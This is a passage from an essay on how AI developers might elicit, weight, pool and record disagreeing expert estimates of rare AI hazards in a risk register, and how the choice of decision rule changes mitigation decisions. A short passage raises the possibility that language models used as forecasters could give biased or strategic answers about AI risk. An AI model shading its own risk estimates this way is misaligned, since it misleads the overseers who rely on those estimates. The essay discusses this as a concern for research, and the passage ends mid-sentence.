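In the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, analysts test experts before relying on their judgments. The experts first answer calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will learn before the study ends. The questions must come from the experts' own field, because an early study found that performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict performance on professional ones.

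For each question, the expert gives three figures: a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. The figures divide the scale into four intervals. For a perfectly calibrated expert, the truth falls into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst compares these expected shares (p) with the observed shares (s):

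D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

D is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they diverge. The expert's score for statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst finds this probability by comparing 2 × N × D, where N is the number of questions, to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

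The table shows two invented experts who each answer ten questions.

| | Lowest interval | Second | Third | Highest interval | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of true values | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert X | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert Y | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Y's ranges are much too narrow, and six of the ten true values fall outside them. A calibrated expert would perform that poorly in about two of every thousand tests.

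Experts could get a good accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness, which is higher when an expert's probability is more concentrated. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and is zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pooled answers the best combined score, then uses the weights in a linear pool. Accuracy scores can differ by factors of hundreds, so they usually determine the weights. Even if Y's answers were twice as informative as X's, and the analyst used no cut-off, X would get 99.6% of the weight.

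In the long run, experts get their best expected score on the calibration questions only by saying what they believe. Nobody scores their answers about the attack itself, so an expert who had earned a high weight could still exaggerate there.

The weights can greatly change a register entry. In the five-expert case, the pooled probability would be 1 in 100 if only A passed the cut-off and 1 in 100,000 if only E did. If only A failed and the others had equal weights, it would be about 1 in 1,900, still just above the company's acceptance criterion. Whether the company may proceed could therefore depend on how the experts answered ten or so questions about other matters.

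Reports on structured elicitation studies normally name the experts without showing who gave which answer. The organisation that commissioned the study keeps that information for reviewers. An AI developer could do the same, so that experts could speak frankly and an investigator could still find out who gave a particular warning.

### Whether performance weights work

Practitioners of Cooke's method have published results from 33 professional studies carried out since 2006, with 320 experts. Most of the experts did badly: 227 had an accuracy score below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, and about a third scored below 0.0001. But 25 of the 33 studies had at least one expert who passed.

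Reputation was a poor predictor of which experts would perform well. In the few studies where experts rated each other, the ratings were negatively correlated with performance. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cited them did about as well as weighting them equally.

Performance weights had the best combined score for accuracy and informativeness in 26 of the 33 studies, and equal weights were best in three. In the other four, the best method was averaging the experts' percentiles, a common shortcut that can hide disagreement. If one expert expects 1 to 3 attacks and another expects 101 to 103, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 51 to 53, which both experts reject. Averaging percentiles had an accuracy score below 0.05 in 18 of the studies.

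These comparisons are biased towards performance weights because they use the same questions to set the weights and to score the results. A fairer test is cross-validation, in which the analyst sets the weights with some of the questions and scores the pooled answers on the rest. The decision analyst Robert Clemen did this in 2008, leaving out one question at a time, and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least this well by chance about one time in five.

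Cooke replied that this test is biased against his method. When the analyst leaves out a question that an expert answered badly, the expert's weight rises, so that expert counts for more in the pooled answer to that question. Abigail Colson and Cooke later set the weights using every possible selection of 80% of the questions and found that performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Chance alone would produce a result that good about once in a thousand times.

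On the questions held back for testing, the performance-weighted answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their accuracy scores were only about 75% as high. They still had the higher combined score because it multiplies informativeness by accuracy. A company that cares more about avoiding surprises in its risk register than about narrow ranges could reasonably choose equal weights based on the same data.

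Nearly all the data come from people who use Cooke's method. Good calibration questions are also hard to find. For an AI hazard, a company could ask how many skilled testers will get past a new safeguard next month, or how a model will score on an unpublished test. Both questions are in the right field, but it is unclear whether they measure the skill needed to judge the risk of a $10 billion attack.

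### Discussion, question wording and extremising

In 2010 Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-part question in three studies of epidemiologists, ecologists and other specialists. Once adjusted to 80% confidence, the experts' ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, so the experts were still overconfident by about 12 percentage points. This was a clear improvement on earlier studies. The four-part question also did better than a three-part version in which the researchers set the confidence level.

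Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the whole IDEA protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 quantities concerning the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and the discussion and second round improved them further. Part of the benefit came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which seems likely to help with AI hazards too, because much of the disagreement in AI surveys comes from definitions.

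The evidence for extremising comes mostly from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, beat its rivals with the help of a formula that gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then extremised the result. Jonathan Baron and colleagues, who worked on the project, gave two reasons why extremising helps. Random errors tend to push an average towards 50%, because an estimate near zero has more room to be too high than too low. Forecasters also give estimates closer to 50% because each knows only part of the evidence.

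Both reasons for extremising are weaker for an expert panel on a rare hazard. The logarithmic pool already avoids much of the distortion from random errors, and experts in an IDEA discussion share much of their evidence before they make their final estimates. A company that held such a discussion and then extremised the results could easily count the same evidence twice.

### What the tests cannot show about rare events

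Cooke's calibration questions test whether experts can identify values that the truth has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding, and ten questions are barely enough to check even that. Experts who are well calibrated at 1 in 20 may also be well calibrated at 1 in 10,000, but these studies cannot show whether they are.

Forecasting tournaments have a similar problem, because many of them penalise forecasters by the square of the error. If an event does not happen, the penalty is 0.0001 for a forecaster who gave it a probability of 1 in 100 and almost zero for one who said 1 in 100,000. If another event does happen, a forecaster who gave it 50% receives a penalty 0.09 higher than one who gave it 60%, which is 900 times the difference in the first case. Skill on ordinary questions therefore determines the ranking, and a forecaster could win while being wrong about rare hazards by a factor of a thousand.

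A direct test would need a very large number of questions. Suppose one expert gives each hazard in a set a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another gives each a probability of 1 in 10,000. If none of the hazards occurred, the set would have to contain about 2,560 independent hazards for the result to favour the lower estimate by ten to one. No developer's register has that many comparable entries.

How a question is asked can affect estimates more than any difference between experts. In research connected with its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in percentages typically said a few per cent. Others saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in N". Their typical answer was below one in a million, at least four orders of magnitude lower.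 Experts may be less easily swayed, but a company should give them all the same answer format and examples, and keep a copy of both with the estimates.

Breaking a scenario into steps brings the questions closer to the range of probabilities that researchers have tested. An expert who gives an attack a probability of 1 in 10,000 might reach that figure by multiplying four steps with a 10% chance each, and people can practise on events with a 10% chance. Errors in the steps still multiply, but if each figure is 1.5 times too high, the overall estimate will be only about five times too high. An error of that size matters less than a thousandfold disagreement, provided the steps cover every way the attack could succeed.

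### SaferAI's study of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has gone furthest in applying these methods to AI. Its method, which Murray and colleagues published in December 2025, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent a type of risk.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, using historical data where possible.
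4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a standard test.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at different levels of the indicator.
6. Combine the estimates by computer simulation.

For misuse, the basic formula is

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself a product of several steps. The experts consider a series of test tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume that it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve, and estimate the factor for attackers with full access to that model. The company can then update its estimate when a new model solves harder tasks, without consulting the experts again.

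The simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's answers, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Unlike Bates's random mixing of survey answers, this keeps each expert's account of the scenario intact.

The result is a mixture of the experts' views. In the five-expert case, a fifth of the draws would come from A and a fifth from E. The average of all the draws would be the linear pool, about 1 in 400, but the company would also have the full distribution, with separate peaks where the experts disagree. If it copied only the average into the register, it would lose that information.

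Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part in an IDEA exercise on one scenario, in which a moderately capable criminal group attacks small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays). The scenario had ten factors with five test tasks each, so every expert had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a range and reasons for each estimate.

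The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. The variation in quantities also grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that this could simply be because a probability cannot exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit.

This result is not reassuring about rare hazards, because the usual measures of spread depend on absolute differences, which are always small between small probabilities. In the five-expert case, the standard deviation is only 0.4 percentage points, even though the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Estimates of 40%, 50% and 60% from three experts would have a standard deviation about 20 times as large. A developer that wants to find its most important disagreements should compare estimates by their ratios or logarithms.

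The experts also varied in how well they recognised their own uncertainty. One might expect experts far from the group's average to give wider ranges. The correlation between an expert's distance from that average and the width of their range averaged 0.38, but was only 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another. These correlations do not measure accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong, but they suggest that equally wide ranges from two experts can mean different things.

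Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for attackers without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. An analyst who saw only the pooled result would have missed both.

Reviewers can catch some errors of this kind. SaferAI asked a cybersecurity expert to check twelve baseline probabilities after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of historical data.

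Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They also expect the method to underestimate total risk when a few extreme events account for most of the damage, because the experts describe their uncertainty about the average loss rather than the full range of possible losses. They recommend modelling extreme events separately. The current method could miss events like the $10 billion attack in the five-expert case.

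*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a larger study, used a simpler form of the same idea. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics that kill 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. If a register recorded both figures, its owner would have a clear reason to revise the entry as soon as a model reached that level.

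### Language models as estimators

Human experts are slow and expensive, and few of them know both AI and the relevant hazard well. SaferAI therefore used human estimates of AI's effect for only one of its nine scenarios. For the other eight, it simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and asking it to reason and answer as each of them.

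On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and always within 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also disagreed less among themselves.

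Some of their answers were inconsistent. They sometimes predicted that a more capable AI would help attackers less, although the instructions said it could do everything the weaker one could. In two of the nine scenarios, their estimates implied that current AI reduces the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that AI tools create friction for skilled attackers, and partly to ranges that were too narrow. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average, so an overconfident estimator can make a hazard look smaller without changing the best guess.

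The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched in September, replaces the human panel entirely with language models. Every week, each model searches the web, chooses its sources and gives probabilities with a short explanation. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results. The institute took the median of four models' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's people, and compared it with the results from its expert panel, which had answered a similar question in May and June.

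| Period | Language models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | not given |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a factor of five. They agreed much more closely than human experts do, but that may not mean much, because two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four probably learned from much of the same text. A risk owner who counted them as four independent experts would overstate the evidence.

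The case for taking the forecasts seriously is that language models have become very good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026 the institute announced that the models had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains that parity means the two groups' results were statistically indistinguishable. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best humans.

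A separate contest gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems lost by about 12 points per question. This fits Cooke's argument that a few estimators with good records can be better than a large group weighted equally.

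Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to the conditional questions a risk register needs, which ask what would happen if AI reached a certain level. SaferAI's simulated experts and AIRO's models both answer such questions. When AIRO's models assumed that AI would improve faster than expected over the next six months, their forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. But about a year before Alexander (2026) wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute tested language models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to thought the models were improving but still behind top superforecasters.

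Alexander also reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year. One miss at 5% is weak evidence, but if forecasters consistently underestimate AI progress, estimates of AI hazards would be too low as well. The 12-month figure of 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, is even harder to check, because none of the forecasting contests can distinguish it from 1 in 1,000.

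Participants in a 2026 workshop on risk modelling were divided about using language models to simulate experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of the workshop's 22 experts, reports both concern about the lack of validation and strong interest in finding out whether the approach works. Earlier research had found that the models' estimates were biased towards well-documented subjects and inconsistent from one model to another. The estimates for cybersecurity were coherent and pointed in plausible directions, but nobody had shown that they were accurate. Agreement with human experts doesn't establish accuracy, because different groups of human experts had also disagreed with each other.

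Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since the systems making the estimates are closely related to those whose risks they are estimating. A more capable model might recognise that its answer will affect a decision about AI and could then give biased or strategic answers. The circularity is particularly direct for OpenAI and Anthropic, because either company could consult AIRO for its own register and find forecasts from its own models.

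Officials and other outsiders may also trust language models' estimates less than those of human experts, even where the models are equally accurate. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining automated estimates with human oversight. The simplest way to do that in a register would be to list a model's estimate separately, with the model version, instructions and reasons, and to have a named person decide how much weight the estimate gets.

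## How the recorded form changes the mitigation decision

The same five estimates can lead a company to opposite decisions, depending on what the risk owner enters in the likelihood field and how the company uses the entry. In the five-expert case, the company has to decide whether to buy the mitigation and whether the risk is low enough to release its model.

### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the probability above which a mitigation is worth its cost. If a mitigation costs c and removes a share r of the probability of an event that would do harm H, then

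break-even probability = c / (r × H)

In the five-expert case, r is 90% and H is $10 billion, so r × H is $9 billion. The break-even probability is about 0.00067 (1 in 1,500) at the first quote of $6 million, and about 0.0017 (1 in 600) at the later quote of $15 million.

Multiplying $9 billion by a probability gives the most the company should pay. The mitigation is worth $90 million by A's estimate, $9 million by B's and C's, $900,000 by D's and $90,000 by E's. It is worth $21.8 million under the linear pool (which averages the five probabilities), $9 million under the median and $3.6 million under the logarithmic pool (which averages their log-odds). A company that records the linear pool buys at either price, one that records the median buys only at $6 million, and one that records the logarithmic pool doesn't buy at all. Extremising the logarithmic pool by a factor of 1.5 lowers the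 value to about $72,000, which is below the value by E's estimate.

The experts' disagreement affects the decision only at some prices. All five would buy this mitigation for $50,000, and none would buy it for $100 million. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if every probability in the set supports it. When a choice meets that standard, the company doesn't need a pooling rule.

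Wisakanto and colleagues argue that for global catastrophes, the size of the harm and a reasoned, non-trivial plausibility matter more to a decision than a precise estimate. That is true of cheap mitigations, but it doesn't much help this company, because both quoted prices fall between $90,000 and $90 million, where the experts disagree about whether to buy.

The calculation counts the whole $10 billion, whoever suffers the loss. If the company counted only its own expected share, say a tenth, the break-even probabilities would be ten times higher and none of the pooled figures would justify buying the mitigation. The calculation also treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $10 million. A company that an attack would bankrupt might reasonably pay more than $10 million to remove that risk.

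### Meeting the acceptance criterion

Without the mitigation, the risk estimate meets the acceptance criterion of 1 in 2,000 under the logarithmic pool, but not under the linear pool or the median. The choice of pooling rule therefore determines whether the company may release the model without the mitigation.

With the mitigation, the linear pool falls to about 1 in 4,100 and the median to 1 in 10,000, so both meet the criterion. A's estimate falls only to 1 in 1,000, so a company that required every expert's estimate to meet the criterion would still have to withhold the model.

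The criterion and the break-even test can also conflict. Using the median, the $15 million mitigation costs more than the expected harm it prevents, but the company can't release the model without it. The decision then depends on how much the company expects to earn from the release, which the exposure formula leaves out.

A criterion can also specify how confident the company must be. Murray and colleagues want risk models to support claims such as 90% confidence that expected yearly damage exceeds a given amount, which a developer or regulator could compare with a limit. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the company can be 40% confident that the probability is below 1 in 2,000 without the mitigation, and 80% confident with it. With the mitigation, the release would meet a rule requiring 80% confidence but not one requiring 90%. The company could not check whether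 it met either rule if it had kept only a pooled figure.

### Three rules for deciding with a range

The range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 contains both break-even probabilities, so the company needs another rule to decide.

One rule the company could use is worst-case expected utility, which Sahlin and Weirich defended in reply to Elga. The company would pick the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule its standard justification in 1989 by proving that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will choose as if they had a set of probabilities and followed the rule. The most distinctive condition is uncertainty aversion, which requires a person who likes two gambles equally to like a mixture of them at least as much, because the mixture may act as a hedge.

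For this company, A's estimate is the worst case whether or not it buys the mitigation. If A is right, the expected loss is $100 million without the mitigation and $25 million with it ($15 million for the price and $10 million for the remaining risk). The company therefore buys, and would do so at any price up to $90 million.

Minimax regret compares each choice with the best one available. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defines regret as the gap between what a choice achieves and the most that any choice could have achieved if the decision maker had known the truth. The company finds the largest regret that each choice could cause, and picks the choice for which it is smallest. At $15 million the regrets are:

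| Choice | If A is right | If B or C is right | If D is right | If E is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | 0 | $6 million | $14.1 million | $14.9 million |
| Do not buy | $75 million | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under minimax regret, the company buys the mitigation, because buying could cause a regret of at most $14.9 million, compared with $75 million for not buying. When there are only two choices like these, minimax regret gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the probability range. Here the midpoint is about 1 in 200, roughly twice the linear pool, so the company would pay up to $45 million.

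The two rules therefore disagree at prices between $45 million and $90 million. *Structural models for policy-making* (2021) gives another example, in which the policy with the better worst outcome has the larger maximum regret because it does much worse than the other policy over part of the range.

Manski also considers decisions that a planner can divide, such as giving one treatment to some patients and another to the rest. Under minimax regret, the planner then chooses a mixture, which limits the damage from either mistake. If the company could buy partial protection at a proportional cost, it would cover about 83% of its users at $15 million. A mixture makes more sense for patients than for an AI safeguard, since attackers could move to the unprotected accounts.

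A more permissive rule allows any choice that has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, calls such choices E-admissible. At $15 million, buying has the higher expected value under A's estimate and not buying has the higher expected value under the other four, so the company may do either. At $6 million the experts split three to two, and the company may again do either.

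Troffaes compares the rules using an example in which a coin has between a 28% and a 70% chance of landing heads, and a player must choose one of six bets. Under the worst-case rule, the player picks a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. But for every probability in the range, some other bet has a higher expected payoff. A company that followed the worst-case rule could settle on a compromise that none of its experts would have chosen. This can't happen in the five-expert case, because A's estimate is the worst case for both choices.

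The table gives the results for every way of recording the estimates.

| Register entry and rule | Highest price worth paying | At $6 million | At $15 million | Meets 1 in 2,000 without mitigation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | $21.8 million | Buy | Buy | No |
| Median | $9 million | Buy | Do not buy | No |
| Logarithmic pool | $3.6 million | Do not buy | Do not buy | Yes |
| Range, worst-case expected utility | $90 million | Buy | Buy | No |
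| Range, minimax regret | $45 million | Buy | Buy | The rule gives no answer |
| Range, any choice an expert's estimate favours | Anywhere from $90,000 to $90 million | Either | Either | By D's and E's estimates only |
| Five separate estimates, no rule | Depends on the expert | Three favour buying | One favours buying | By D's and E's estimates only |

Nobody can show that one of these answers is optimal. Manski accepts this about decisions under uncertainty in general, and says that a planner can only call a choice "reasonable" by some stated criterion. He proposes that researchers say which possibilities are credible and society says what it values. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, notes that government science advisers often work similarly, reporting the range of expert opinion to decision-makers.

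A company could follow the same division by keeping the individual estimates in the register and having a named executive choose the decision rule. If the risk owner enters only a pooled figure, the analyst who picks the formula may in effect make a $15 million decision without the executive knowing there was a choice.

### Whether the most alarmed expert decides

The main objection to worst-case rules is that they give control to whoever is most worried. In the five-expert case, a company using worst-case expected utility would buy the mitigation even if B, C, D and E all thought an attack was impossible. Consulting more people can raise the highest estimate but never lower it. If a sixth expert said 1 in 10, the company would be willing to pay up to $900 million.

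Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show that this problem is general. Planners often like minimax rules because they avoid arbitrary probabilities, but the result may depend on an equally arbitrary choice of a few extreme scenarios. If a planner has to set n quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer, however many the planner considered. Under minimax regret, the company's decision depends on only two of the five experts, A and E.

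The linear pool is open to much the same objection, since it would fall to about 1 in 1,900 without A. The mitigation would then be worth only $4.7 million, and the company would not buy it at either price. A has so much influence because buying wastes at most $15 million, while not buying gives up an expected $75 million if A is right.

Another reply is that the company doesn't have to put every estimate in the set. The set in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem represents the decision maker's own preferences, and the theorem doesn't require a company to include every opinion it hears. Anderson and Zachary suggest limiting which probabilities the planner considers, for example by requiring that an extreme scenario be no more likely than a central one. Suppose the company decides that A is no more likely to be right than either B or C. The worst case then weights all three equally, for a probability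 of 1 in 250, and the highest acceptable price falls from $90 million to $36 million.

The company could also give the estimates different weights within a regret rule, as *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) proposes. At $15 million, it would still buy the mitigation unless it weighted A's estimate less than about a fifth as heavily as E's.

The choice of set can matter as much as the choice of rule. Bradley points out in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* that most theories take the size of the set as given, although someone has to decide it before they can choose reasonably. He builds on an approach in which the decision maker needs more confidence, and so a wider set, when more is at stake. In the five-expert case, the company might use only the range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 for minor decisions. The worst-case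 rule would then support paying up to $9 million, and minimax regret just under $5 million.

These replies weaken the objection, but they all require the company to judge which experts are credible, and much of the appeal of worst-case rules was that they avoided this judgment. The company can defend its judgment more easily if it makes it before it knows the price of the mitigation and writes down its reasons. Applying a worst-case rule to whatever estimates the company receives is hard to justify, particularly since an expert who wants the mitigation can secure it by exaggerating.

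Another weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the supplier raises its price to $46 million. The company declines, because its largest possible regret is $44 million if it declines and $45.9 million if it buys. The supplier then offers a second product that removes 99% of the risk for $52 million. If A is right, that product would bring a net gain of $47 million, so the largest possible regret from buying nothing rises to $47 million. The company now buys the first product, although its price and effect are unchanged. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a planner's money could exploit this.

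### How robust each choice is

The calculations so far treat the mitigation's effectiveness and the harm from an attack as known. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and economics, describes robust decision making as a way to find the strategies least harmed by wrong assumptions. Analysts using this approach apply methods such as the worst-case and regret rules to several uncertain quantities at once. One study cited in the review varied the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, the damage from warming and the importance of environmental goals relative to economic growth.

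Climate researchers face a disagreement much like the one in the register. Several dozen groups run different models, and nobody has been able to identify the best one. Manski reports that researchers usually combine the outputs into a single projection, partly because they believe policymakers want one. He and two colleagues instead treated each credible model as possibly correct and chose a policy by minimax regret.

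The company can also check how its decision depends on the share of the risk that the mitigation removes. At $15 million, a company using the linear pool should buy only if that share is at least 62%. The threshold is about 30% under minimax regret and 15% under worst-case expected utility. At $6 million, the mitigation must remove at least 60% of the risk for a company using the median to buy it. If tests showed that the mitigation removed only half the risk, the linear pool would no longer justify buying at $15 million, nor would the median at $6 million.

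The size of the harm also affects the decision. If the attack would do $100 billion of damage instead of $10 billion, the mitigation would be worth $36 million under the logarithmic pool, and the company would buy it at either price under every pooling rule except the extremised one. A register that records five probabilities but only one severity may therefore omit an equally important disagreement.

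### The value of settling the dispute first

The company could also pay for research before deciding. Suppose that each expert is equally likely to be right and that research could reveal which one is. Without the research, the company would buy the mitigation at $15 million, for an expected gain of $21.8 million − $15 million = $6.8 million. With the research, it would buy only if A was right. There is a 1 in 5 chance of that, and the gain would be $75 million, so the expected gain is $15 million. Settling the dispute is therefore worth about $8.2 million, the difference between the two expected gains.

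All of that value comes from avoiding a purchase that would be a mistake if A is wrong. The company would gain nothing more by finding out which of the other four is right, since all their estimates favour not buying. At a price of $6 million, settling the whole dispute is worth only $2.2 million, because an unnecessary purchase would waste less money.

Research rarely gives a definite answer. Suppose a test of skilled attackers would raise an alarm 80% of the time if A is right and 10% of the time if A is wrong. The company would buy the mitigation only after an alarm, for an expected gain of about $11.2 million. This makes the test worth up to $4.4 million, about half the value of a definite answer.

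The form of the register entry affects whether anyone considers such a test. If a company records only the logarithmic pool, the mitigation appears to be worth $3.6 million, well below its price, and nothing in the entry shows that answering one question could raise that value to $90 million. The linear pool gives the right expected value under these assumptions, but it doesn't show which question to investigate either. The company needs the separate estimates and the reasons behind them to identify that question.

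Under the worst-case rule, information can even have negative value, so people who follow the rule will sometimes pay to avoid learning more. The mathematician I. J. Good proved that new information has a positive expected value for someone with exact probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dilation, in which new evidence widens a probability range, partly undermines this result for people who use ranges.

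In the earlier example of dilation, two experts put the risk at 1 in 1,000 but disagree about what suspicious requests would show. Both consider the mitigation worth $9 million, so the company declines to buy it for $15 million. Whatever the company learns about the requests, one of the experts will raise their estimate to 0.18%. Under the worst-case rule, the mitigation will then be worth $16.2 million, and the company will buy it. Both experts can predict this and now think the purchase would waste $6 million, so they would advise the company not to look into the requests. Minimax regret avoids the problem in this case because the midpoint of the range stays close to 0.1%.

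### Risk matrices and order-of-magnitude bands

A risk matrix combines a likelihood category with a severity category to give a rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these tables mathematically and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks, which he calls range compression, and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When the more frequent hazards tend to be less severe, a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than chance would. Cox also concluded that the categories can't be used to allocate money effectively between mitigations.

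*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reports that more and more scientists, engineers and managers have since supported this criticism. It says the matrices remain popular because they are simple and because their advocates recommend them particularly when there is little or no data, as with many AI hazards.

The framework by Wisakanto and colleagues puts its order-of-magnitude bands into a matrix that combines nine likelihood levels with six severity levels to give a risk level from 0 to 9. An attack that does $10 billion of harm falls in the third severity level, which starts at $7 billion. The likelihood bands have edges at exactly 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, so all five experts' estimates fall on an edge.

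| Expert | Risk level if the estimate goes in the higher band | Risk level if it goes in the lower band |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 |
| B and C | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 2 |

The matrix labels each row by its lower limit, which suggests the higher band, but two assessors could easily read it differently. They might then record A and B at the same risk level despite a tenfold disagreement, or record B and C at different levels even though B and C agree exactly.

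Even for estimates away from the edges, the bands are too wide to show whether the mitigation is worth its price. In the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the mitigation is worth between $9 million and $90 million, so the company can't use the band to decide whether to pay $15 million. The next band down contains both the acceptance criterion and the break-even probability for the $6 million price. Under the older military standard mentioned earlier, the "remote" category ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, so the mitigation could be worth anything from $9,000 to $9 million.

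The framework's matrix can also produce the ranking errors that Cox described. Suppose one hazard has a 50% chance of doing $6 billion of damage and another has a 2% chance of doing $8 billion. If the only harm is financial, the first gets a risk level of 5 and the second gets 6. A company that funded mitigations in order of risk level would start with the second hazard, even though its expected loss is $160 million and the first's is $3 billion.

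When assessors disagree substantially, Wisakanto and colleagues have them compare their assumptions and reconsider. The team doesn't have to agree fully, and it selects the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk. If A were still at 1 in 100 after the discussion, the entry would be level 6 even though nobody else put the risk above level 5. The team would in effect have applied a worst-case rule before anyone compared the mitigation's cost with its benefit. The framework's log preserves the assessors' reasons, but an executive who saw only the summary would not know whether level 6 was the whole team's view or one person's.

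## Experiments on people who read the estimates

An executive who sees all five estimates may not use them as a decision rule requires. People also react to whether the experts agree, to the words beside a number and to the fact that a company did a calculation at all. Researchers have measured these reactions in insurers, members of the public and mock jurors. Most of the disagreements they tested were far smaller than the thousandfold one in the five-expert case.

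### Conflicting experts and agreed ranges

People generally prefer two sources that agree on something vague to two that disagree about something precise. *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies that found this when both pairs of sources were equally believable and gave equivalent information. The preference was strong when the possible outcome was good. When it was bad, people were almost evenly split, and when a bad outcome was also likely, they tended to prefer the conflicting sources, perhaps because one of them gave some hope. People considered conflicting sources less credible whether the outcome was good or bad.

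Every hazard in a register is a bad outcome, so Smithson's results suggest that readers may not much mind seeing disagreement in a register but may think less of the experts.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011) ran the closest test of professional readers, reported in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*. They asked 80 people at US insurance companies, about two-thirds of them actuaries, to price cover for homes that would each produce a $100,000 claim if disaster struck. Two modelling firms supplied the yearly probability of disaster. In one version both firms said 1%, in another both said it lay between 0.5% and 2%, and in the third one firm said 0.5% and the other 2%. Each participant saw all three versions, each with a different hazard. The table gives the average (geometric mean) premium for a one-year contract, before administrative costs.

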